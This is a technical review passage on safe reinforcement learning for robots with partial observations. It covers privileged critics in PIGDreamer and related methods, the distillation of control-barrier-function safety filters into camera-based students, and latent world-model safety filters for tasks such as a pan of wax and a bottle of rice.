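*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) explains why giving the critic the true state can speed up learning. The analysis covers a critic that receives both the state and the policy's memory, and it assumes a fixed rule for updating the memory and critics that are linear in fixed features. The upper bound on the critic's error has three terms when the critic receives the state. Without the state, it has a fourth, caused by histories that leave the same memory but imply different beliefs about the state. This term is multiplied by 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 for a discount factor γ of 0.99, and more training does not remove it.

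This term is zero when the critic sees the state. But another part of the bound on the policy's performance can be larger, and comparing two upper bounds does not prove that one method always learns faster. Lambrechts and colleagues note that, in theory, the optimal policy is the same with either critic.

In some experiments, a privileged critic improves performance greatly. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) trained a floating robot with eight thrusters to reach a target position despite faults that only the critic could observe. With four faulty thrusters, the robot succeeded in 70.2 per cent of episodes, compared with 82.4 per cent for a policy that received the fault information directly. Even a policy without memory reached 66.4 per cent with the privileged critic, whereas the best recurrent policy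 without that critic reached 4.0 per cent. This suggests that the critic matters far more than memory here, provided that all these policies trained with the same faults. However, success means reaching the target, so these figures don't measure collisions.

### What PIGDreamer's theorem compares

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, apply privileged critics to problems with an explicit cost limit. A constrained POMDP asks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. Their asymmetric version assumes that the true state is available when the algorithm computes these expected values. It first computes the best achievable value of each state,

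V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′) ],

and then averages V*(s) over the belief. The theorem states that this average is never lower than the best value achievable from observations alone. Huang and colleagues conclude that privileged information yields better policies and that agents without it underestimate risk.

The inequality is correct, but neither conclusion follows from it. Suppose an obstacle blocks either the left or the right side of a road with equal probability, and fog hides which. A policy earns 1 for passing on the free side and 0 for hitting the obstacle. V*(s) takes the maximum over actions chosen with knowledge of the state, so it equals 1 in both states and its average is also 1. But a policy that sees only the foggy images can earn at most 0.5 on average, however it was trained.

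Huang and colleagues use the same formula for costs, including the maximum, which gives the cost of deliberately choosing the worst action. If a collision costs 1, the formula gives 1 with the state and 0.5 without it, which makes the agent without the state appear to underestimate risk. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives 0 and 0.5, so the estimate with the state is too low. An exact history-state cost critic for the policy being trained has neither error, because its average over possible states is the true expected cost.

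The algorithm itself avoids this problem because its critics estimate the reward and cost of the current policy. PIGDreamer trains two world models, one from images and one from privileged information such as the robot's velocity and the positions of hazards. Both simulate the same actions for 15 steps. The policy receives only the image model's encoding, while the critics receive both models' encodings, which makes them similar to a memory-state critic.

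Privileged information also shapes the image model through representation alignment. During training, a separate part of the model computes an encoding from both the image and the privileged information. A loss term penalises the difference between this encoding and the one computed without privileged information, which trains the model to include in its image encoding whatever it can infer about the state. The image encoder resembles the perception model in PSRL, except that its output is not in physical units.

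### Higher reward, but not always lower cost

Huang and colleagues compared PIGDreamer with several other methods. SafeDreamer uses no privileged information. The distillation method copies a state-based teacher into an image-based student. Informed-Dreamer trains its image encoding to reconstruct the privileged information, and Scaffolder gives privileged information to critics, predictors and an extra policy for exploration. These are averages over three tasks from the Guard benchmark:

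| Method | Reward | Cost | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | 4.52 | 4.24 | 15.0 |
| Distillation | 1.08 | 11.87 | 21.5 |
| Informed-Dreamer | 3.27 | 4.43 | 16.5 |
| Scaffolder | 3.38 | 4.67 | 25.3 |
| PIGDreamer | 10.68 | 4.59 | 19.1 |

PIGDreamer earned more than twice the reward of SafeDreamer, but its cost was slightly higher. Privileged information therefore improved performance here without improving safety. Most of the cost came from one task with a humanoid robot, where PIGDreamer's cost averaged 10.56.

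On Safety-Gymnasium, a second benchmark, Huang and colleagues set a cost limit of 2 per episode of 1,000 steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* introduced one of the competing methods, Safe-SLAC, which trains a safety critic on a learned encoding of the images without privileged information. Safe-SLAC failed on two of the five tasks and exceeded the cost limit considerably. Distillation had a higher cost than PIGDreamer on all five tasks, averaging 6.9 compared with 1.3.

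Huang and colleagues describe PIGDreamer's cost on this benchmark as near zero, but the figures they report for the same tasks vary between comparisons:

| Task | Compared with distillation | Compared with another way of simulating runs | Compared with model-free methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 4.2 |
| PointButton1 | 2.01 | – | 12.5 |
| PointPush1 | 1.15 | – | 0.4 |
| RacecarGoal1 | 1.17 | 0.83 | 6.8 |

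They don't explain these differences. In the last column, PIGDreamer exceeds its limit on three of the four tasks, so it is unclear how reliably the method meets the constraint.

The privileged critics also contributed little on their own. When Huang and colleagues removed representation alignment but kept the other privileged components, the policy performed only marginally better than without any privileged information. In the thruster experiment, by contrast, the critic accounted for most of the improvement. One possible reason is that a world model already gives the policy a useful memory, which leaves less for a better critic to improve.

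### Motor limits on a robot with legs and wheels

*MUJICA* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses privileged critics for a four-legged robot with wheels on its feet. The policy receives only measurements from the robot's joints and motion sensors, with no camera input. The reward and constraint critics also receive quantities such as the robot's true velocity, its collisions and the distance from each wheel to the ground. One constraint counts the motors whose torque exceeds what they can deliver at their current speed. The algorithm adds a penalty with a fixed weight when it estimates that the expected cost is above its limit, rather than adjusting a Lagrange multiplier.

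In simulation, over 90 per cent of the recorded thigh-joint samples violated the motor limits without this constraint, compared with less than 3.5 per cent with it. A real robot running the policy also climbed a one-metre platform without triggering its motor protection. These results support using the constraint, but they do not isolate the effect of giving its critic privileged information, because Li and colleagues did not test the same constraint with an ordinary critic.

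The motor limits are called "hard" constraints, although the formula limits only an expected discounted sum. The policy acts 50 times a second, so a violation rate of 3.5 per cent would mean nearly two violations per second for a joint. A motor may tolerate this, but the same kind of limit would be of little use for collisions.

### From a cost limit to a certificate

A policy that spends two steps in the unsafe set in every episode meets PIGDreamer's limit of 2, so meeting the limit doesn't rule out a violation in every episode. A limit of 0.05 on the undiscounted number of unsafe steps would keep violations to at most 5 per cent of episodes, but only if the true expected cost is within it. The cost critic only estimates that cost, and its estimate may be badly wrong in states that training rarely visited.

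Designers can check the cost by running the finished policy, but Huang and colleagues use only 10 episodes per evaluation. Even if 10 independent episodes contain no violations, the true violation rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

A better cost estimate can help training produce a policy that violates the requirement less often, but designers still have to certify that policy by other means. PIGDreamer's policy depends on a recurrent world model when it runs, and this memory makes it much harder to check with TASC. Designers also cannot calibrate a perception-error bound for this policy, because its encoding is not a predicted state. If the latest image contains enough information to drive safely, a policy without memory is easier to verify with TASC or an image generator.

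## Copying a state-based safety filter into one that sees images

A privileged critic is used only during training, so nothing checks the finished policy's actions while it runs. A safety filter checks those actions and replaces any it classifies as unsafe, like the monitor that Hunt and colleagues put around an end-to-end policy. Designers can build a filter that uses the true state, run it in a simulator, and train a second network to reproduce its corrections from camera images. This is called distillation, with the state-based filter as the teacher and the image-based copy as the student.

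### The smallest correction to a proposed action

The teacher uses a control barrier function, the same tool that earlier limited how fast a cart could approach a wall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the general theory for systems whose state s changes according to

ds/dt = f(s) + g(s) · u,

where u is the action. (In this section, f and g describe the motion, not the camera and the perception model.) As before, h is zero or more exactly in the safe states. Its rate of change is

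dh/dt = L_f h(s) + L_g h(s) · u.

L_f h is the rate at which h would change without any action. L_g h contains one number for each component of the action, which gives that component's effect on h. The function h is a control barrier function if every state has at least one available action that satisfies

L_f h(s) + L_g h(s) · u ≥ −k · h(s),

where k is a positive constant. If the controller always chooses such an action, a system that starts safe stays safe. The proof also requires that the action not change abruptly with the state and that h have a non-zero slope at the boundary of the safe set. Unlike a TASC certificate, this guarantee has no horizon, so it cannot hold in a state from which a crash is already unavoidable.

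To interfere as little as possible, the filter solves a quadratic program at every step. It looks for the action u that minimises ‖u − u_prop‖², where u_prop is the policy's proposal, among all actions that satisfy the inequality. If the proposal already satisfies it, nothing changes. Otherwise, with one inequality and no limits on the action, the solution is

u = u_prop + (shortfall / ‖L_g h‖²) · L_g h,

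where the shortfall is the amount by which the proposal misses the inequality.

Suppose a robot sets its velocity directly, and the centre of an obstacle is 0.8 metres ahead and 0.6 metres to the left, so 1 metre away. The robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from the centre, so h, the distance minus 0.5, is now 0.5. With k = 1, the robot may approach the obstacle at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The policy proposes driving straight ahead at 1 metre per second, which would bring the robot closer to the obstacle at 0.8 metres per second. The shortfall is 0.3, and L_g h has length 1 and points away from the obstacle. The filter therefore adds 0.3 metres per second in that direction, and the robot moves forward at 0.76 metres per second and to the right at 0.18.

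The program has one inequality for each obstacle, so with several obstacles it may have no solution, for example when two people approach the robot from opposite sides.

### Restricting the teacher to visible obstacles

In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) train a student for a wheeled robot with one forward-facing colour camera, in places with fixed obstacles and one walking person. The student takes three recent frames, the robot's speed and the proposed action, and outputs a corrected action without estimating the state. They train it in a photorealistic copy of each place, made from video by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. The simulator adds moving people and supplies the true positions.

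This robot controls its acceleration and turning rate, so a barrier based only on distance would not work. Neither has an immediate effect on the distance, so L_g h would be zero. The teacher instead uses a barrier from *Beyond Collision Cones* (2025):

h = v_x + λ · v_y² + μ.

Here v_x is the obstacle's velocity relative to the robot along the line between them, which is negative when the two approach each other, and v_y is the sideways component. The positive numbers λ and μ depend on the clearance. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, h is −0.3 for a person approaching head-on at 0.8 metres per second, which counts as unsafe. If the person also has a sideways velocity of 0.6 metres per second, h is 0.06, which counts as safe because the two will probably pass each other.

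The simulator provides every position, but the teacher uses only some of them. For fixed obstacles, it uses the nearest surface in each direction within the camera's view. It considers the person only if they were in the field of view in at least one of the student's three frames. It then extrapolates their position using their velocity from the latest of those frames.

An unrestricted teacher would give the student contradictory examples. Suppose two situations produce the same images, but in one a person is hidden around a corner. The unrestricted teacher brakes only when the person is there. The student would learn an average of the two responses, which may be too little braking to protect the person and is unnecessary when no one is there. The restricted teacher acts the same way in both situations, so the student can copy it, but neither teacher nor student brakes before the person appears.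 The restriction may also be incomplete. As Yoo and colleagues describe it, the test is based on the field of view, and a pillar can hide a person within that field.

The person's velocity may be out of date by the time the teacher uses it. *Beyond Collision Cones* assumes a known, constant velocity, so Yoo and colleagues add a margin. They model the velocity error as normally distributed, with a larger spread along the walking direction than across it, because pedestrians change speed more readily than direction. From this they estimate the standard deviation σ_h of the barrier value h, and they replace h with h − β · σ_h. If σ_h is 0.2 and β is 2, a state counts as safe only if the original h is at least 0.4.

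They call this a margin "rather than a probabilistic guarantee". The margin warrants caution partly because the assumed spread stays fixed, even though a velocity estimate becomes less reliable the longer the person is out of view. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (2026) starts from the same barrier but treats the obstacle's control inputs as a disturbance.

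### Labelling actions near the safety boundary

The student learns by imitating the teacher and receives no reward. Its main loss is the squared difference between its action and the teacher's. Yoo and colleagues used reinforcement learning only to train one of the three policies that the filter wraps, using a standard algorithm called soft actor-critic. The other two are a policy that imitates a planner and ViNT, a navigation network that its developers trained on data from many robots.

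For each policy and each place, Yoo and colleagues record 800 runs without a filter and 800 with the teacher. The unfiltered runs contain dangerous situations that the teacher would have prevented, and the filtered runs resemble what the robot will encounter after deployment.

In a given situation, a policy usually proposes similar actions, which may all be safe or all unsafe. In the worked example, the filter leaves a forward speed of 0.6 metres per second unchanged but corrects 0.7, because the limit is 0.625. A student that has only received corrections for a proposal of 1 metre per second has little information about where that limit lies. Yoo and colleagues therefore add random proposals at each recorded state, with extra ones near the boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, and have the teacher label them. This needs no further simulation and increases the data for each place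 from about 1.5 million to 12 million examples.

Because corrections are rare, the student could achieve a low loss by copying the proposal and ignoring the images. An auxiliary task makes this less likely. During training, a second output predicts from the image features alone whether the person is in view, which forces the image network to represent people. The task does not require it to represent distance, speed or fixed obstacles. The published ablations do not test the student without this task, so its contribution is unknown.

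### Fewer collisions, in simulation and on a real robot

Yoo and colleagues tested the filter with all three policies in three simulated environments, running 100 trials for each combination. Each row of the table averages the nine combinations, so it covers 900 trials.

| Filter | Reached goal (%) | Hit fixed obstacle (%) | Hit person (%) | Ran out of time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 25.4 | 21.6 | 4.1 |
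| SAFER-Splat | 63.0 | 7.6 | 19.8 | 9.7 |
| NeRF-CBF | 37.0 | 14.9 | 18.7 | 29.4 |
| Student | 74.0 | 3.1 | 10.8 | 12.1 |
| Teacher | 76.8 | 1.2 | 7.3 | 14.7 |

SAFER-Splat and NeRF-CBF are earlier filters that need a three-dimensional model of the scene while the robot runs. In these tests they also received the person's true position, which the student did not. But their barriers don't account for the person's velocity, while the teacher's barrier does, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the student's advantage comes from distillation and how much from a barrier better suited to moving people.

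The velocity margin clearly helped. Without it, the student hit the person in 15.3 per cent of trials instead of 10.8 per cent, although it ran out of time less often. The evidence for the extra proposals is weaker. A student trained on one policy's runs without extra proposals avoided all collisions in 83.6 per cent of trials. Adding only the extra proposals reduced this to 81.6 per cent, but combining them with data from all three policies raised it to 86.1 per cent.

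Yoo and colleagues ran 10 trials with the filter and 10 without it for each combination on a real robot. Five people who did not appear in the training data walked in the robot's way. Collisions fell from 51 in 90 trials without the filter to 19 in 90 with it. This is a large improvement, but if the trials were independent, the true collision rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere between about 13 and 31 per cent.

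All these tests took place where the student had trained, with policies whose runs were in its training data. The exception was a command to keep driving forward at 0.75 metres per second whatever lay ahead. In the examples shown, the filter braked or steered away, but Yoo and colleagues give no failure rate for this test. They leave unfamiliar places and policies to future work.

### How much error the guarantee tolerates

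Suppose a teacher's action u_T satisfies the barrier inequality, and the student's action is u_T + d, where the error d has length at most e. Then

dh/dt = L_f h + L_g h · u_T + L_g h · d ≥ −k · h − ‖L_g h‖ · e,

because the product L_g h · d can be no lower than −‖L_g h‖ · e. It reaches that value when the error points in the direction that reduces h fastest. The student can therefore violate the inequality by up to ‖L_g h‖ · e. To compensate, the teacher must satisfy the stricter condition

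L_f h + L_g h · u_T ≥ −k · h + ‖L_g h‖ · e.

In the worked example, let e be 0.2 metres per second. Without the extra margin, the student might approach the obstacle at 0.7 metres per second instead of 0.5, and over time h could fall to −0.2, putting the robot 0.3 metres from the centre. With the margin, the teacher permits only 0.3 metres per second, so the student's approach speed stays within 0.5. The drawback is that the teacher stops approaching at 0.7 metres from the centre and has to back away if the robot gets any closer, so an action that does this must always be available.

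If designers don't know e in advance, they can settle for keeping the system within a slightly larger safe set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops this property, called input-to-state safety. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) adds the term ‖L_g h‖²/ε₀ to the right-hand side of the barrier inequality. For any error up to e, h then stays above −ε₀ · e²/(4k). In the paper's example, with k = 1 and errors of up to 3, this limit is −2.25 for ε₀ = 1 and −0.225 for ε₀ = 0.1. The smaller ε₀ protects better but keeps the system further from the boundary than it usually needs to be. The paper therefore lets ε₀ vary with h, so that the extra caution can apply mainly near the boundary.

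Neither result gives Yoo and colleagues' student a guarantee. Training makes the average squared error small, but the derivation requires a limit on the error for every image the robot may receive. As with the perception model in PSRL, the average can be small even when a rare error is large, and the squared error does not distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. The existing velocity margin cannot also cover the student's errors, because errors in the person's velocity may already use all of it.

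The teacher has no safety guarantee for the student to inherit. With the teacher, the robot collided in 8.5 per cent of simulated trials, even though the teacher received the true position of everything it considered. People can enter the robot's path from outside the camera's view or change speed, and the quadratic program may have no solution. Yoo and colleagues discard training samples for which the program found no optimal solution. These probably include states where every available action violates some inequality, so the student has no examples of what to do there.

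### Ways to bound the student's error

*End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) proves that an image-based student can stay safe under three conditions. Every point on the boundary of the safe set must be within a distance r₁ of some training state. At each training state, the student's error must be at most M. Near the boundary, the student's actions at any two states must differ by at most L times the distance between those states. For any state within a distance r of a training state, the student's action then differs from the teacher's action at that training state by at most L · r + M. A sufficiently cautious teacher can compensate for this difference, keeping the student within a slightly enlarged safe set.

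Only the student's behavior at the boundary of the safe set matters for safety, because the system cannot leave the set without crossing it, so the student can follow a very different path from the teacher's and still be safe. A small average error in copying the teacher would not be enough to guarantee safety. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that an imitator's error during a run can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run, even in stable systems. This result applies to smooth, deterministic imitators that learn only from the expert's runs, and the problem does not arise if those runs are varied enough.

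Cosner and colleagues' conditions are hard to meet with a camera among moving people. When a person steps out from behind a pillar, the image and the correct action can change abruptly, so L may be very large. Covering the boundary also takes many samples. In Yoo and colleagues' experiments, the robot and the person have eight state variables in total, so the boundary has seven dimensions. A grid with ten points along each dimension would require ten million states. Cosner and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum and car, which have two and three state variables. Both stayed safe, but Cosner and colleagues acknowledge that the constants for the car were probably much smaller than the proof requires.

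Designers can also measure the error over whole runs. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, copy a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead by solving an optimisation problem but carries out only the first action. They design the original controller to tolerate action errors of up to 0.0051, where actions range from 0 to 2. They then run the copy from random starting states. In 99.87 per cent of 34,980 runs, its error never exceeded that limit. With 99 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of new runs from the same distribution are therefore stable and meet all constraints. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) designs the training to achieve a chosen error limit, which makes this check unnecessary.

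Both methods copy controllers that act on the true state, and Hertneck and colleagues' example has only two state variables. The whole-run test should also work for images in a simulator, where the teacher can label every step. But it would need a teacher that is provably safe despite such errors, and its result would hold only for the simulator's images.

### A planner that guides reinforcement learning

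*PriPG-RL* (Amiri, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a privileged teacher within reinforcement learning, a model predictive planner that receives the positions of all obstacles. The policy, for a four-legged robot, receives only four numbers, the coordinates of the robot and of the goal. The policy uses no camera, so the work does not test learning from images.

For the first 100,000 steps, the robot carries out the planner's actions. After that, the policy acts alone and trains on the soft actor-critic loss plus a penalty for deviating from the planner, multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate is 0.5 when the critic rates the planner's action and the policy's equally, and it falls towards 0 when the critic rates the policy's action higher. The policy can therefore depart from the planner to earn more reward, whereas Yoo and colleagues' student is trained only to match its teacher. The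 critic receives the same four numbers as the policy, not the true state.

The paper's theorem is about the training gradient and does not cover safety. When several hidden situations produce the same observation, the penalty pulls the policy towards a weighted average of the planner's actions in those situations. If the planner passes an obstacle on the left in one situation and on the right in another, that average may lead straight into the obstacle.

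Across five training runs in simulation, the policy reached the goal without crashing in every evaluation episode. An earlier method that also learns from a planner crashed in 65 per cent of episodes, and ordinary soft actor-critic failed to learn the task. However, the six obstacles never moved, so the policy could learn where they were from its own coordinates. Amiri and colleagues also tested the policy on a real robot, using motion capture to supply its position, and it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. The policy is not guaranteed to satisfy the planner's constraints, because the planner is not used after training and nothing limits how far the policy's actions differ from the planner's.

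## When the observations do not reveal what safety depends on

Limiting a teacher to visible obstacles gives the student examples it can copy, but a person outside the camera's view is still in danger. Most of the uses of the true state described so far work well only if the history of observations determines the variables that safety depends on.

### Two states with the same image

Suppose a car has only a forward-facing camera, and the vehicle ahead stops suddenly. Half the time a lorry is close behind, so braking hard causes a collision and the car has to change lanes. The other half, a motorcycle is alongside, so changing lanes causes a collision and the car has to brake. The camera records the same images in both cases. If the policy brakes with probability p, it collides with probability

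½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½,

whatever p is.

Labelling even a million such images with the true state does not let the policy tell whether a lorry is behind the car. A perception model trained on them learns that the probability of a lorry is one half, which is correct but does not help the policy choose an action. A privileged critic learns which action is safe in each state, but the policy update averages over both states and favours neither action. The labels do show the designers the problem. They can then add a rear camera, give the policy a memory of the lorry it overtook a minute ago, or make the car keep a larger gap so that it never has to brake hard.

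Copying an expert can fail even when a good image-based policy exists. Suppose two equally likely states look identical, but braking is necessary in only one of them. Failing to brake when necessary carries a penalty of 100, and braking needlessly carries a penalty of 1. The best image-based policy always brakes, for an average penalty of 0.5. An expert that sees the true state brakes only when necessary, so a student that reproduces the expert's action frequencies brakes half the time in both states, for an average penalty of 25.25.

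Cai and colleagues prove that unlimited data does not remove this kind of loss. Their example has one step, two states, two observations and two actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. The student's loss can come arbitrarily close to (1 − γ)/4 or exceed it, where γ measures how well the observations separate the states. The bound is zero at γ = 1, when each observation identifies its state.

### The deterministic filter condition

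Cai and colleagues then give a condition under which copying an expert does work. The first observation must determine the initial state, and at every later step there must be a function ψ with

s(t) = ψ(s(t−1), a(t−1), o(t)).

Anyone who knows the previous state and action can then work out the current state from the new image. By induction, the history determines the state at every step.

The condition can hold even when individual images do not identify the state. If the initial state is known and the motion is deterministic, it holds even if the images contain no information, because the policy can compute the state from its own actions. It also holds if no two states can produce the same image, or if some number of recent images and actions always determines the state.

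Designers can then solve two easier problems separately. They train an expert on true states with any standard algorithm, run it, and record the previous state, the action, the new image and the current state at each step. They then train a decoder on these records to approximate ψ. The deployed policy gives the decoder its own last estimate in place of the true previous state, and passes the decoder's output to the expert.

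The number of episodes and the computing time grow only polynomially with the horizon and the numbers of states, actions and observations. Without access to states, learning can require far more samples in the worst case. If determining the state requires the last ten steps and there are five actions, the number of samples needed can be on the order of 5^10, or about 10 million.

If the decoder makes a mistake in at most 1 per cent of the expert's runs, the policy's probability of a violation exceeds the expert's by at most 1 percentage point, because the two behave identically until the first mistake. However, the bound on the number of episodes counts every possible observation separately, and there are 256 to the power 9,216 grey-scale images of 96 by 96 pixels. The bound is therefore not useful for policies that use a camera, and their designers have to rely on a network to generalise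 between images.

The condition fails for the braking car if its initial speed or brake strength varies, because the first image shows neither. Later images may reveal both, but by then the car may have coasted one step too long. When motion is random, the condition can hold only if the next image reveals the outcome. For example, a gust that pushes the car sideways doesn't violate the condition if the next image shows the car's new position, but it does if glare hides the road at that moment.

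### When a few images are uninformative

*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) examines how accurately the state can be predicted from recent images in three simulated walking and running tasks. The networks that made these predictions had a persistent error, especially early in a run. Song and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect training could also cause such an error, but conclude that exact recovery of the state may be too strong an assumption.

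In a milder case, an image identifies its state with probability 1 − δ and can otherwise be arbitrary. If the motion is deterministic, earlier images make up for a bad one, and the remaining uncertainty shrinks exponentially over the run. A student with access to the full history then loses only an amount proportional to δ, however long the run is.

Random motion can remove this protection. In the worst case, the state changes completely at random at each step, so earlier images contain no information about the current state and the policy has to guess whenever an image is bad. The chance of at least one wrong guess therefore grows with the length of the run, and a longer memory does not help.

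Song and colleagues' experiments fit this analysis. Without motor noise, training a student on the expert's actions in situations the student itself had reached earned the most reward, and the student learned faster than ordinary reinforcement learning from images. As motor noise increased, reinforcement learning overtook the student. Some experts also taught better when trained with more noise than the student would face, clearly for a simulated humanoid and slightly for a dog. The suggested reason is that these experts act similarly in similar states, so confusing two such states matters less.

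All these experiments measure reward, but the last point applies to safety too. A policy does not need to know which of two states it is in if the same action is safe in both. Identical images make safety impossible only when no single action is safe in every state that could have produced them, as with the lorry and the motorcycle.

### Safety filters on a learned encoding

For some hazards, designers cannot even write down the state. No short list of numbers describes sweets spilling from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, build a safety filter on a world model instead. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers z, and a transition model predicts the next encoding z′ after an action a. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, gives positive values for safe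 encodings and negative ones for unsafe. The filter then uses the value

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) ).

V is the lowest value of ℓ the system will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If ℓ is 0.5 now but even the best action leads to −0.2, V is −0.2, and failure is unavoidable although nothing has spilled yet. The filter lets the policy act while V is positive and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. Nakamura and colleagues approximate V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so the robot does not have to cause further spills to learn it.

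On a simulated car that must avoid an obstacle, this filter classified states almost as accurately as one trained on the true state. But the image showed the car's position, the filter also received the car's heading, and the speed was constant, so the observations revealed everything that safety depended on.

### Estimation gaps and prediction gaps

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, study such filters when the observations lack information that safety depends on, and distinguish two faults. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is violating the requirement now. A colour image of a pan, for example, does not show its temperature. In a prediction gap, a violation is visible once it happens but cannot be reliably predicted from the observations. A camera shows spilled rice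 on a plate but does not show beforehand whether an opaque bottle is full.

To measure an estimation gap, they use the mutual information between the observation X and the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after it. Subtracting H(Y | X) from H(Y) and dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1.

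H(Y | X) is hard to compute for images, so the average logarithmic loss of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's output is used instead. Apart from sampling error, this loss cannot be lower than H(Y | X), so the resulting estimate of the mutual information I(X; Y) is a lower bound. A low estimate may mean that the image lacks information about Y, that the encoder discarded it, or that a linear classifier could not extract it.

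They applied the measure to two robot-arm tasks, one with a pan of wax, where the extra sensor is a thermal camera, and one with a bottle of rice, where it is a touch sensor on the gripper.

| Input | Wax: share of uncertainty removed | Wax: accuracy | Rice: share of uncertainty removed | Rice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.962 | 0.994 |
| Extra sensor | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.221 | 0.838 |
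| Both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.968 | 0.995 |

In a related test, about 90 per cent of the wax sequences were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have been about 90 per cent accurate. The 87 per cent accuracy for the wax may therefore reflect little ability to tell safe sequences from unsafe ones. Mutual information is a better measure here because it is zero for such a classifier, whose constant answer removes no uncertainty. The wax estimates are rough, however, because only four of the 40 recordings were left for evaluation.

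The colour camera's score of 0.962 for the rice is also correct, since spilled rice is easy to see. The measure covers only the present label, so it cannot detect a prediction gap.

### A pan of wax

In the wax task, the arm holds a pan over a hotplate, and the wax must not exceed 72 degrees Celsius. The policy leaves the pan where it is, so the filter has to lift it in time. Kim and colleagues trained the world models on 180 recordings of a person moving the arm up and down by remote control. They used the thermal camera to label overheating, even for the model that received only colour images.

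With colour images alone, the filter lifted the pan in 3 of 20 trials. The world model's errors help to explain why. When predicting 16 steps ahead, it wrongly predicted overheating in 15 per cent of test sequences, compared with 0.4 per cent for a model that also received thermal images. In one of these sequences, the colour model predicted that the wax would overheat even though the robot was lifting the pan. If lifting appears to lead to failure as often as waiting, training gives the filter little reason to lift.

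Kim and colleagues then changed only the training. The new world model still received colour images, but it had to reconstruct both the colour and thermal images. The robot needs no thermal camera after training.

| World model | Pan lifted | Thermal brightness when the filter intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Colour images only | 3 of 20 | 0.587 ± 0.303 |
| Colour input, thermal images as training targets | 20 of 20 | 0.522 ± 0.208 |
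| Colour and thermal input | 20 of 20 | 0.695 ± 0.073 |

Overheating begins at a brightness of 0.75. The temperatures here assume that brightness rises linearly over the thermal images' range of 57 to 77 degrees, which puts that threshold at 72 degrees. The filter with thermal input intervened at about 71 degrees, give or take 1.5, and the filter trained on thermal targets intervened at about 67 degrees, give or take 4.

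Training with thermal targets improved the colour model's prediction of consequences, but it did not add information to the colour images. The encoder receives only those images, so no training could have added any. The measured share was 0.15, slightly below the earlier 0.221. On a score that combines missed and false predictions of safety, where 1 is perfect, the original colour model had 0.899 and the model with thermal input had 0.986. Thermal targets raised the colour model's score to 0.943. Kim and colleagues call this a close match to the model with thermal input, but the gain is only about half the difference between the two original scores.

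Privileged training can therefore teach a filter what to do but not when to do it. Lifting the pan cools the wax at any temperature, so the model can learn this without being able to read the temperature from a colour image. The filter succeeds because lifting is safe whether the wax is at 60 degrees or 71, and its only drawback is that it often lifts too early. If the task also required the wax to reach 70 degrees, the filter would often fail by lifting too early.

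The outcome was worse in a simulated version of the task, where a vehicle heats up inside a hot region but the colour image does not show that it has burnt until it leaves. The filter trained on colour images learned to stop the vehicle inside the region, where the damage never becomes visible. The filter trained on thermal images learned to drive the vehicle out before it overheated.

### An opaque bottle

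In the rice task, the arm tilts a bottle over a plate, and spilling more than five grains counts as a failure. The bottle was empty in half of the 650 training recordings. Before the robot carries out a planned sequence of movements, the world model predicts the probability of a spill, and the filter stops the robot if this probability reaches a threshold.

Kim and colleagues first ran 50 trials with a full bottle and no intervention. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the colour model had predicted a spill probability below 20 per cent. The model with touch made this mistake once. Yet the two models had scored 0.988 and 0.991 on the combined measure for predictions 16 steps ahead, so a designer who looked only at that measure would have missed the difference.

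They used conformal prediction on these 50 spills to choose thresholds that should let through at most 12 per cent of spilling movements. The threshold was 0.24 with touch and 0.02 without. A threshold of 0.02 means, by the conformal formula, that the colour model gave six of the 50 spilling movements a probability of spilling of about 2 per cent or less.

| World model | Poured from a full bottle | Poured from an empty bottle |
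|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 7 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Colour and touch | 7 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Both filters let through 14 per cent of the pours from a full bottle, close to the target. The colour filter did so by refusing most movements, including 82 per cent of the harmless ones with an empty bottle. Calibration corrected the overconfidence, but the colour filter still could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one. The guarantee limits only the share of spilling movements that get through, so a permitted movement can still be likely to spill. When half the bottles were full, 7 of the 16 pours that the colour filter permitted ended in a spill, compared with 7 of 37 with touch.

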